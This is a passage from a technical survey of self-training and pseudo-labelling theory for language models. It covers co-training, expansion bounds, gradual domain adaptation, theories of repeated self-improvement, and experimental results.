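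These studies measure agreement between models on the same question, not whether one model's errors on different questions push its training in the same direction. But a single legal misconception can easily affect many questions. If a model applied another country's time limit for bringing a claim to every Colombian case, its wrong votes would all reinforce the same rule. A larger batch would contain more examples of the mistake and would not average it out.

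A preference for long answers is another shared error, because it can affect the reward on every question, including those the model answers correctly. When Wilson and colleagues used response length itself as the reward, the corrected cosine for Qwen3-1.7B-Base was −0.415. Length also distorted Intuitor's self-certainty reward. On Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected cosine rose from 0.536 to 0.959 once they controlled for length. On the two Llama models it stayed below 0.8 even with that control, so length was not the only bias. The self-rewarding models of Yuan and colleagues may have had a similar problem, since their responses more than doubled in length.

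Wrong labels can add up even when all they share is a quirk of wording. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models on simple arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. According to Gupta and Joshi, a checker that wrongly rewarded responses containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker instead rewarded responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly, because the damage depended on how often the model already used the rewarded wording and how much extra reward that wording brought.

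## Assumptions about how the inputs are structured

A student can be more accurate than its teacher if similar inputs usually have the same correct label and the student has to treat them alike. Suppose a teacher labels 20 film reviews that differ only in wording, and gets 17 right. A student that must give all 20 the same label agrees with the teacher most often by choosing the right one, so it corrects the other three. If the teacher had got 17 wrong, the student would get all 20 wrong. Several theorems on self-training make this idea precise, but they cover classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. Only some of their assumptions make sense for a language model that writes its answers.

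### Clusters and the gaps between them

The cluster assumption is that inputs form clumps and that inputs in the same clump tend to share a label. The boundary between two labels should then run through the sparse regions between clumps, which is the low-density separation assumption. Neither assumption determines which label belongs to which clump, so that information has to come from a few gold labels or a reasonably good teacher.

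Entropy minimisation, which Lee used to explain why pseudo-labels worked, relies on low-density separation. It adds the average entropy of the predictions on unlabelled inputs to the training loss. A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.06 for a 99/1 prediction. A classifier is usually least certain near its boundary, so a boundary through the middle of a clump leaves many inputs with high entropy, and training tends to push it into a gap. That gap may be the wrong one, and a classifier that confidently gives every input the same label also has low entropy. RENT rewards low entropy in a language model's next-token distributions, where nothing obvious corresponds to the gap between clumps.

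Consistency, a related requirement, means that the prediction stays the same after a small change to the input that does not affect the correct label, such as slightly cropping a photograph or paraphrasing a sentence. Training can enforce this by penalising the model when its predictions for two versions of an input differ. This ties the prediction for each input to those for its near neighbours, and chains of neighbours can connect a whole clump of inputs.

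### Two views of one input

Co-training relies on a second description of each input. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) classified university web pages using a few labelled examples. One description, or view, is the text of the page, and the other is the text of the links that point to it. They trained a separate classifier on each view and used each classifier's predictions as labels for the other. For example, if "my advisor" in a link suggests a faculty member's page, the page-text classifier can learn from the pages those links point to which words appear on faculty pages.

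Blum and Mitchell's theory assumes that either view alone is enough to determine the label. It also assumes that the two views are independent given the label, so that among faculty pages, the wording of a link gives no information about the wording of the page. The link classifier's mistakes on faculty pages are then unrelated to the wording of those pages, so the page classifier can learn from its labels as if the errors were random noise, which many learning methods can average out. Blum and Mitchell proved that under this independence assumption, unlabelled examples can turn a classifier only slightly better than chance into an arbitrarily accurate one, provided that the correct labels are learnable from randomly corrupted data.

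They also doubted that the condition was realistic. Different people usually write a page and the links to it, which makes independence somewhat plausible. But if the views were independent, the unlabelled pages alone would almost determine the correct labelling, because the views would always agree under only four labellings: the correct one, its exact reverse, all positive and all negative.

A weaker assumption is that the views connect examples. Two pages with identical text must have the same label, and so must two pages with identical link text. Chains of these matches join examples into groups, and each group needs only one gold label. Blum and Mitchell used this idea to explain Yarowsky's results on the word "plant", with the document as one view and the surrounding words as the other.

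Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition called expansion. Roughly, it requires that whichever examples both classifiers already label confidently, there are enough others that exactly one of them labels confidently. Those labels can then be used to train the other classifier, so the set grows. Balcan and colleagues proved that expansion is sufficient for repeated co-training to succeed and, to some extent, necessary. Expansion also explains why co-training runs for several rounds, since one round would be enough under independence. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001) had earlier proved an error bound that supports the common practices of labelling only the confident cases and favouring classifiers that agree.

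Co-training can also improve a prompted language model. *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (2022) reports that, on a task with six classes, training spread labels to more examples for some classes, with a small loss of precision, and corrected wrong labels for others.

But many problems have no straightforward division into two views, as *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) points out. A maths problem, for example, usually comes with only a single statement. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) adds that the results on independence and expansion cannot explain why related single-view methods work.

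### Expansion with a single view

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) extended the expansion assumption to inputs with a single view and to teachers that make confident mistakes. Its theorem uses four definitions.

Let $\mathcal{B}(x)$ be the set of slightly altered versions of input $x$. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets overlap. The neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(V)$ of a set of inputs $V$ contains the members of $V$ and all their neighbours.

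Let $P_i$ be the distribution of inputs whose correct label is $i$. The data satisfy $(a,c)$-expansion if, for every class $i$ and every set $V$ with $P_i(V) \le a$,

$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}.$$

With $c = 5$, any small set of reviews in a class has a neighbourhood at least five times as large within that class.

The inconsistency $R(G)$ of a classifier $G$ is the share of inputs for which some slightly altered version gets a different label from the original. Separation requires that the correct labelling $G^*$ satisfies $R(G^*) \le \mu$ for a small $\mu$. This means that few inputs lie so close to another class that a slight alteration changes their correct label.

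The teacher $G_{\text{pl}}$ has to be right on more than two thirds of every class. If $\bar a$ is its error rate on its worst class, this means $\bar a < 1/3$. The data must also satisfy $(\bar a, \bar c)$-expansion with $\bar c > 3$, and the bound uses $c = \min\{1/\bar a, \bar c\}$. The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = \frac{c+1}{c-1}\,D(G, G_{\text{pl}}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,R(G) - \text{Err}(G_{\text{pl}}),$$

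where $D$ is the share of inputs on which student and teacher disagree, and $\text{Err}$ is the true error rate. The last term does not depend on the student, so training can ignore it. Wei and colleagues proved that the best student $\hat G$ satisfies

$$\text{Err}(\hat G) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(G_{\text{pl}}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

The main step is a lemma that $\text{Err}(G) \le \mathcal{L}(G)$ for every classifier $G$. The correct labelling $G^*$ disagrees with the teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong, so $\mathcal{L}(G^*)$ is at most the right-hand side of the bound. If the student can represent $G^*$ (a form of realizability), then the student that minimizes $\mathcal{L}$ has a value of at most $\mathcal{L}(G^*)$.

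The lemma holds because a consistent student that repeats some of the teacher's mistakes loses more agreement with the teacher than it gains. Suppose the teacher mislabels 100 of 1,000 inputs in a class, $c$ is 5, and the student is perfectly consistent. If the student repeats 30 of those mistakes, the 30 inputs have a neighbourhood of at least 150, and the student must mislabel all of them to stay consistent. The teacher mislabels at most 100 of the 150, so the student contradicts at least 50 correct labels to match 30 wrong ones, and it would agree with the teacher more often if it labelled every input correctly.

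The two sides balance at 25 repeated mistakes, whose neighbourhood of 125 inputs contains at least 25 correctly labelled ones. The student can then keep 25 old mistakes and add 25 new ones, for an error rate of 5%. In general, each of these counts is the teacher's number of mistakes divided by $c-1$, so the bound on the student's error is $2/(c-1)$ times the teacher's error. At $c = 3$ this factor is 1, and the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

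The table gives the bound for a teacher with 10% error in every class:

| Separation failure $\mu$ | Student error, $c = 5$ | Student error, $c = 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | at most 5% | at most 2.5% |
| 1% | at most 7.5% | at most 4.75% |
| 2% | at most 10% | at most 7% |
| 4% | at most 15% | at most 11.5% |

With perfect separation, the bound on the error after self-training is half the teacher's error at $c = 5$ and a quarter of it at $c = 9$. Since $c$ cannot exceed $1/\bar a$, which is 10 here, the bound cannot fall below about 2.2% for this teacher. If separation is imperfect, with just 2% of inputs too close to another class, the bound at $c = 5$ is no better than the teacher's error.

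The theorem also depends on how the teacher's mistakes are distributed across classes. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the teacher mislabels every example of one class and no others. Its overall error is 10%, but $\bar a$ is 100% and the theorem does not apply, because that class has no correct labels to spread.

Wei and colleagues give an example that satisfies the conditions, in which each class is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in many dimensions. With a suitable neighbourhood size, these data satisfy $(0.16, 6)$-expansion. A teacher with up to 16% error in each class then produces a student with at most two fifths of the teacher's error, plus the separation term. The training examples are too far apart for their neighbourhoods to overlap, so expansion holds only for the full distribution, and the student has to generalise across the space between examples.

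The evidence for real images is indirect. Wei and colleagues used an image generator in place of the true distribution and searched its whole output space for neighbours of misclassified images. They displayed typical mistakes alongside correctly classified neighbours that were much closer than any image in a training set of 100,000 generated images. This makes expansion plausible for images, but it doesn't show that $c$ is above 3.

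Stronger alterations should help by enlarging neighbourhoods and so raising $c$, which may explain why aggressive image augmentation works well in practice. But they also raise $\mu$ if they change the correct label. For example, a handwritten 6 is still a 6 when rotated by 10 degrees, but becomes a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees.

### Students of weaker teachers

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a strong student with a much weaker teacher, and tests expansion on text. It distinguishes pseudo-label correction, where the student is more accurate than the teacher on inputs the teacher labelled, from coverage expansion, where the student does well on inputs the teacher left unlabelled.

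Lang and colleagues used a crude rule as the teacher for film reviews from IMDb. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counts words could reproduce this rule perfectly by ignoring every word except these two, and would learn nothing beyond it. They therefore gave the student SentenceBERT embeddings, lists of numbers from a pretrained network that represent a text's meaning, and trained a linear classifier on them. This student cannot easily fit the rule's mistakes, because reviews with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

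For the labelled reviews in one class, let $\alpha < 1/2$ be the teacher's error rate, and let $D$ be the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher. The expansion number $c$ now measures how well correctly labelled reviews connect to mislabelled ones. A large enough set containing a share $s$ of the correctly labelled reviews must have more than a share $cs$ of the mislabelled reviews as neighbours. (This $c$ is on a different scale from the one in the earlier theorem.) If the student is reasonably close to the teacher's labels, its true error is at most

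$$D + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is the share of inputs on which the student is not consistent across the neighbourhood. With $c = 0$ and $\nu = 0$, the bound is simply disagreement plus teacher error, which holds for any student. The student is guaranteed to beat the teacher only if $c$ is large enough to outweigh the disagreement.

A second version of the theorem relaxes consistency. The student only has to give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours, so every input may have a few neighbours that the student labels differently. But expansion must still hold after a small share of the links between neighbours are removed. This version is closer to how people train real models, since few use methods that guarantee consistency for every small change.

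To measure expansion, Lang and colleagues treated paraphrases as neighbours. They generated some with a paraphrasing model that could not use either keyword, and had GPT-4 write others that included the correct keyword. The table shows the results for labelled reviews, with student errors from the worst of five training runs and a tighter version of the bound:

| True class | Measured expansion | Teacher error | Student disagreement with teacher | Bound on student error | Student error |
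|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews, where the bound had guaranteed an improvement. It did slightly worse than the teacher on positive reviews, where expansion was weaker. On reviews the teacher didn't label, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing.

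The theory therefore distinguished a success from a failure, though in only two cases. The check may also overestimate the minimum expansion. Finding the set with the worst expansion is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers trained classifiers on many random samples and took the lowest expansion they found. The check also needs gold labels to identify the teacher's mistakes, so a developer without them could not run it.

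In this setting, the student could not easily copy the rule's mistakes. Self-training lacks this advantage because, as Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien noted, a model already fits its own labels perfectly. Something else has to make mistakes hard to copy, such as a penalty for inconsistency or a vote over many samples that differs from the model's usual answer.

### Inputs that change gradually

Self-training can also extend labels to a distant target in steps, through inputs that are each close to the last. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) uses labelled data from one period and unlabelled data that drifts away from it over time. In gradual self-training, the model labels the first unlabelled batch and trains on those labels, then the updated model does the same with the next batch, and so on.

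One of their datasets contains American high-school portraits, which a network had to classify by gender. The labelled portraits date from 1905 to 1935 and the test portraits from 1969 to 1973, with 14,000 unlabelled ones from the years in between. Another dataset contains handwritten digits. The labelled digits are upright, and the test digits are rotated by 55 to 60 degrees.

| Training | Rotated digits | Portraits |
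|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training directly on the target | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

On the digits, the order of the data accounted for most of the difference. Slightly changing the mix of data from batch to batch did not work as well as slightly rotating each digit. When the intermediate batches contained upright digits and a growing share of fully rotated ones, gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy.

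The theorem behind the method measures the shift $\rho$ by how far the inputs have to move between batches, using the one that moves farthest. This distance must be smaller than the classifier's margin $1/R$, the gap that it tries to keep between its boundary and the data. If $L$ is a loss between 0 and 1 that is never below the error rate, one step gives

$$L_{\text{new}} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_{\text{old}} + \alpha^* + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

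where $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier can reach on the new batch and $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples. If each batch moves by half the margin, the factor is 4, and after three steps the starting loss could be 64 times as large. Kumar and colleagues found examples in which the loss really does grow exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data. They also constructed a case in which self-training doubles the loss although the data do not shift at all. The theorem limits the damage from self-training and does not promise an improvement.

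Without regularisation (a restriction that keeps the classifier simple), gradual self-training can return the previous model unchanged. An exact copy of that model is also the best fit to soft labels, which preserve its probabilities. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes hard labels, which keep only the top choice, as a small modification of the loss, but they had a large effect in a separate comparison on rotated digits. Accuracy there was 83.8% with regularisation and hard labels, 44.1% with soft labels, and 45.8% without regularisation.

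A harder problem is rarely a slightly changed version of an easier one, so a sequence of problems from easy to hard usually isn't a gradual shift, even if it looks like one. A digit rotated by 30 degrees looks almost the same as one rotated by 27, but a logic puzzle about six people can require much longer reasoning than one about three.

### Two Gaussian clouds

Stronger assumptions about the inputs give stronger results. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) assumes two equally common classes whose inputs form symmetric clouds around opposite centres, as in a pair of Gaussians. The clouds can overlap, so even the best classifier makes errors. If the teacher's error is below a fixed constant, self-training with about $d/\varepsilon^2$ unlabelled examples in $d$ dimensions brings a linear classifier within $\varepsilon$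 of the best possible error, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many examples. If the centres are far enough apart, a number of gold labels proportional to $d$ is enough to train the teacher, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

The theorem requires the "weak learner" in the paper's title to be very accurate. For Gaussian clouds and the more favourable of the paper's two standard loss functions, the formula for the constant allows a teacher error of at most about 0.16%. Worst-case constants are often far too strict, so weaker teachers may also succeed, but the theorem does not cover them.

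*The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) calculates how a self-trained linear classifier behaves when the number of dimensions and the amount of data grow together. With few rounds of self-training, it worked best to select reliable examples, use nearly hard labels and make large updates. With many rounds, soft labels and small updates worked better, because small errors were less likely to enter the model at each step. This fits the finding by Kumar and colleagues that hard labels work better, since their model had only a limited number of steps to adapt to changing data.

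Takahashi found that when the classes were strongly imbalanced, ordinary self-training still did better than training on the labelled data alone, but much worse than training with correct labels. The classifier's weights grew too large relative to its bias, the constant that sets how readily it predicts each class. Moving from soft to hard labels over the rounds and fixing the bias at its initial value nearly closed the gap. The calculations use the replica method from statistical physics, which usually gives correct predictions but is not a full proof.

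### Why written answers are a poor fit

False assumptions about structure can do harm. If a clump contains inputs with two different labels, consistency forces the student to give them all the same label. A film review and a copy with one added "not" may be close by any simple measure of distance, yet have opposite labels. Wei and colleagues' bound accounts for this through $\mu$. When $\mu$ is large enough, as in the last row of the table above, the student may be worse than its teacher.

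For open-ended questions, it is hard even to define a useful neighbourhood. In the restaurant bill example, raising the tip from 20% to 25% changes the correct total from $108 to $112.50, so treating small edits as neighbours violates separation. Paraphrases preserve the answer, but they do not connect different problems. If $V$ contains every wording of one bill problem, all of its neighbours are already in $V$, so $c$ is 1, while the theorem requires $c$ to be greater than 3. A model that leaves out the appetiser in every wording would have no correctly labelled neighbour to learn from. Film reviews do not have this problem because thousands of different reviews share the label "positive".

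The theorems also assume a short list of labels. If every possible total is a separate class, many classes contain only one problem. A teacher that gives the same answer to every wording of that problem has an error rate of either 0% or 100% on the class. To meet the requirement of less than one third error in every class, it must already answer these problems correctly. Judging a proposed answer as correct or incorrect fits the theory better because there are only two labels. But a correct solution and an incorrect one can differ by a single digit, so the separation assumption is again doubtful.

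The student in the theorem also differs from the one that training produces. Wei and colleagues prove their guarantee for the best possible solution to an objective that is averaged over the whole distribution and includes a penalty for inconsistency. Their lemma also gives a weaker bound for imperfect solutions, and they extend the results to finite samples for networks with a large margin. But ordinary fine-tuning on pseudo-labels doesn't penalize inconsistency. In the experiments on language models, the closest counterpart is perhaps training PaLM on four formats of each answer, which encouraged it to give the same answer however the prompt was laid out.

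Recent theory for generated text makes different assumptions. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) assumes structure within a response instead of similarity between questions. One condition is that each token gives at least a minimum amount of information about the next:

$$I(Y_t; Y_{t-1}) \ge \rho.$$

The other condition is that the entropy of the next token, given everything before it, never exceeds a constant $\kappa$. Both conditions are reasonable for fluent text, where grammar and the argument so far limit what can follow. Neither depends on whether the answer is correct. A fluent solution that leaves out the appetiser can satisfy them as well as one that includes it, so they cannot replace expansion as an explanation of how right answers would correct wrong ones.

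## What happens over repeated rounds

In the earlier example, a filter that kept 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raised accuracy from 60% to 80%. If training reproduces the kept answers exactly and the same two rates apply to the new model's answers, accuracy rises to 91% after a second round and 97% after a third. With $a$ for the share of right answers kept and $b$ for the share of wrong ones, every round multiplies the odds of a right answer by $a/b$, so after $t$ rounds

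$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^t \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Even a model that starts at 10% would reach 94% in five rounds. Real runs usually level off much sooner, so at least one assumption in this calculation must be wrong.

### Why the ideal calculation fails

The least realistic assumption is that the rates stay at 80% and 30%. They would if the filter's errors were independent each time it judged an answer. But a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same answer would always accept the same 30% of the model's wrong answers and always reject the rest. The two filters do equally well in the first round. After perfect training on the kept answers, however, the model produces only answers that the consistent filter accepts, so that filter no longer removes anything.

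| Round | Accuracy, verdict redrawn each time | Accuracy, verdict fixed for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 91% | 80% |
| 3 | 97% | 80% |

A model that grades its own answers may give the same answer different grades on different tries, but it tends to overlook the same mistakes. Those repeated oversights would be enough to explain why the generation-verification gap nearly vanished within a few rounds in Song and colleagues' experiments.

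The calculation also treats all questions as one pool. Suppose a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. The filter would raise the accuracy of the training data from 50% to 73%, but only by keeping a larger share of the questions the model can already answer than of the ones it can't. Unless training on those questions helps with the others, the model stays at 50%.

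Finally, the model never fits its training data perfectly. If this lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points per round, the same filter with constant rates raises accuracy to about 95% and no further. A model that starts below about 2% gets worse, because filtering adds less than the 3 points lost to imperfect fitting.

### Three theories of repeated rounds

Three recent theories describe how self-training changes from round to round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses the probability a model gives to its most likely response. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's uncertainty about its ordinary responses with its uncertainty about the ones it selects. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026)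 analyses accuracy but assumes that an external check removes every wrong answer.

| Theory | Quantity | Main assumptions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Self-Rewarding Works* | Probability of the model's own likeliest response | Realizability, plus a minimum confidence and margin on every question in every round | The influence of the starting model fades exponentially |
| Sun and colleagues | Uncertainty of ordinary and selected responses | The gap between them drives both down, and ordinary responses change faster | Both level off exponentially |
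| Liu and colleagues | Accuracy | An external check on every answer, realizability, few questions far harder than average | Guaranteed accuracy rises, then levels off below 100% |

### Confidence in the model's own favourite

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* uses the log-probability of a response under the current model as the reward. Each round trains the model on $n$ pairs of sampled responses with a form of DPO, using the current model as the reference. With perfect training, each round would produce the power distribution from the theory of sharpening.

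With limited data, a single round can fail. The paper counts a question as a failure if the new model gives its own likeliest response no more than half of the probability. For some hard cases, the share of such questions is at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model and $\Pi$ is again the set of models that training could produce. Raising $C$ from 2 to 1,000 makes this bound about 22 times as large.

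For repeated rounds, the paper gives an upper bound. After $T$ rounds, the share of questions on which the model gives its likeliest response a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is no more than about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{\min}}} + \frac{\sqrt{C}}{(1+\sqrt{n\,p_{\min}})^{(T-1)/2}}\right].$$

Here $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that any of the models, from the starting model to the final one, gives its most likely response to any question. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest log-ratio between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely responses, again over all questions and rounds. Only the second term in the brackets contains $C$, and it shrinks exponentially with $T$. With $n = 10{,}000$, $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and $C = 50$, the bracketed expression equals 17.1 after one round, 12.1 after two, 10.6 after three and 10.1 after five.

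The paper concludes that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, but the bound supports this less strongly than it appears to. Because $p_{\min}$ also covers the starting model, $C$ is at most $1/p_{\min}$. The term that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the constant term, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. If the starting model has very low confidence on even one question, $p_{\min}$ is small, and it remains in the bound however many rounds are run.

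Both constants must also hold for models that training has not yet produced. A developer could check the starting model's confidence, but assuming that confidence stays above a fixed minimum in every later round comes close to assuming the stability the theorem is meant to explain. The paper argues that exact ties between responses are negligible, but near-ties can still make the bound much larger. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.400 and 0.399, the bound is over 50 times as large as with 0.40 and 0.35.

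The theorem measures stability by the model's own confidence in whichever response the final model prefers. A model that answers the restaurant bill problem with $96 every time is therefore a complete success by this measure, whether or not $96 is correct.

### A closing gap between solver and verifier

Sun and colleagues call the model a solver when it answers questions and a verifier when it chooses among its own answers. The solver's uncertainty $U_s$ is the average negative log-probability of one sampled response per question. In the verifier step, the model grades several responses to each question and discards those with low grades, and a program then selects the remaining response with the highest log-probability per token. The verifier's uncertainty $U_v$ is the average negative log-probability of the selected responses, which are then used to fine-tune the model.

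The theory assumes that the gap $G = U_s - U_v$ drives both quantities down:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG - b), \qquad \alpha > \beta.$$

In these equations $\beta$ is a rate of change, not the strength of a KL penalty. Subtracting one equation from the other gives an equation for the gap alone, with the solution

$$G(t) = \frac{b}{k} + \left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}.$$

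The solver catches up with the verifier, and as the gap closes, both change more slowly. Suppose $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the gap starts at 10 and ends at 2, and half of the remaining change takes two epochs:

| Epoch | Solver uncertainty | Verifier uncertainty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| 4 | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| 6 | 26 | 23 | 3 |
| Limit | 24 | 22 | 2 |

A larger initial gap leads to a larger total improvement. In principle, a developer could fit these curves to the first few epochs and use them to decide when to stop.

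Sun and colleagues derived the equations from an analogy with potential energy in physics, not from the mathematics of training, so they call their approach phenomenological. They fitted exponential curves to ten epochs of training on mathematics problems, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini the curves explained over 90% of the variation in uncertainty. The fit is encouraging, but the test is not very demanding, because an exponential curve can fit most short series that flatten smoothly.

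The prediction that some gap may remain at the end is less secure. Sun and colleagues start from a general driving force that is zero only when the gap is zero, which would eventually close the gap completely. A gap remains only when they replace this force with a straight-line approximation. For example, if the true force were $G^2$, replacing it with its tangent line at the starting gap would leave half of the gap forever, while under the exact equation the gap would slowly shrink to zero.

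In these experiments, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K, without gold labels. In most runs, rising accuracy was strongly correlated with falling uncertainty. But for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was slightly positive (about 0.17) and not statistically significant. The theory has no separate term for correctness, so it cannot be used to distinguish these cases. Shorter responses also lower $U_s$.

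Earlier training seems to use up some of a model's potential to improve through self-training. Sun and colleagues compared three versions of a one-billion-parameter model. The fitted rate $\alpha$ was 146.3 for a version with basic fine-tuning and 16.0 for a version that had also received extra mathematics training and reinforcement learning.

### More right answers, more training data

In Liu and colleagues' theory, the model answers $n$ questions, an external check keeps only the correct answers, and the model is fine-tuned on those. This setup is closer to STaR than to self-training without gold labels, but it shows the effect of repeated rounds when every label is right.

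If the model's accuracy is $x$, about $nx$ answers pass the check. Leaving out a small allowance for chance, the next model's accuracy is, with high probability, at least

$$F(x) = 1 - h - \frac{A}{\sqrt{nx}},$$

where $h$ is the share of questions on which the model does much worse than its average, and $A$ grows with the size of $\Pi$. A better model passes more answers through the filter, the extra data reduce the error in the next round, and the model improves again.

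For example, suppose $h = 0$, there are 1,000 questions and $A/\sqrt{n} = 0.2$. A model that starts at 30% accuracy has about 300 answers to learn from, which guarantees an accuracy of 63% after one round. The next round has at least about 630 answers and guarantees 75%. After that, the guarantee levels off at 77%. The guarantee rises from round to round only for models that start between about 4% and 77%. With four times as many questions, this range widens to between 1% and 89%.

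A guarantee that stops rising doesn't prove that the model stops improving, so the theory explains levelling off only if the guarantee tracks the model's actual performance. As with the sharpening guarantees, the absolute numbers are unrealistic. Taken literally, the formula's guarantee for a seven-billion-parameter model rises only with at least a trillion questions. Liu and colleagues argue that the set of models reachable in practice is much smaller than the formula assumes.

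Their experiments roughly match the shape of the theory. DeepMind Mathematics is a collection of generated problems, of which these runs used an easy selection:

| Model | Task | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GSM8K | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 27.5% | 28.7% | 29.8% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | DeepMind Mathematics | 18.9% | 35.2% | 36.4% | 36.1% |
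| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | DeepMind Mathematics | 55.9% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | DeepMind Mathematics | 97.9% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.7% |

Models in the middle of the range improved most, and those near either end gained little or got worse. More data also helped. With only 600 GSM8K questions per round, Qwen3-8B fell from 27.5% to 21.6% in the first round and recovered only to 23.5% after three rounds. With 2,400 questions it reached 30.7%, or 32.9% with up to 16 attempts per question.

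The GSM8K results call for some caution because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 18.1% in this study, while Prabhudesai and colleagues measured 90.6% for the same model on the same benchmark. The prompt or a limit on response length presumably lowered the models' scores. Still, every training answer had passed an external check, so wrong final answers cannot have caused the declines. Saturation during self-training is therefore not by itself a sign of bad pseudo-labels.

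Liu and colleagues also found that the order of the questions can matter. On ten types of problem, they compared training on easy, then medium, then hard questions with training on the same mixture in every round. The easy-to-hard order finished from 10.6 points ahead to 6.6 points behind. According to their theory, it helps most when the steps in difficulty are moderate.

Without an external check, a filter with a minimum vote share of 60% admits more questions as the model's votes concentrate on one answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Growth in the training set from one round to the next then shows only that the model has become more confident.

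### Training with no filter at all

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested repeated self-training without a filter. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on all of its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. The training used no outside signal and gave no preference to confident answers.

On average, the first update in such a loop should do nothing. For answers sampled exactly from the current model $\pi$, the expected gradient is

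$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and a single number in the model controls the odds of A over B. Training on A raises that number by 0.3 units, and training on B lowers it by 0.7. Since A comes up 70% of the time and B 30%, the changes cancel on average.

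When a filter assigns weights $w$ to the answers, the expected gradient becomes $\text{Cov}(w, \nabla_\theta \log \pi)$, so the systematic part of the update comes entirely from differences in weight between answers. Later updates in the same pass use answers sampled with slightly older model parameters. On questions the model has not yet trained on in that round, the expected update moves the model back toward the distribution that produced the answers, so it does not sharpen the model.

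### Why the unfiltered loop sharpens anyway

In the experiment, the model did become sharper. Its average entropy per token on its own answers fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats (entropy units based on natural logarithms). Sumit and colleagues traced this to two common training choices that break the argument's conditions.

The larger effect came from training on each answer twice. After the first pass, the model already gives the answer more probability than it did when the answer was sampled. The second pass reuses that answer instead of sampling a new one, so the training updates no longer have to cancel out. As an extreme case, suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, gives the right answer to each with probability 0.7, and trains on one sampled answer per question until it is certain of it. It ends up certain of the right answer to about 700 questions and of a wrong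 answer to about 300. Its sampled responses are still 70% accurate, but its confidence has risen from 70% to 100%.

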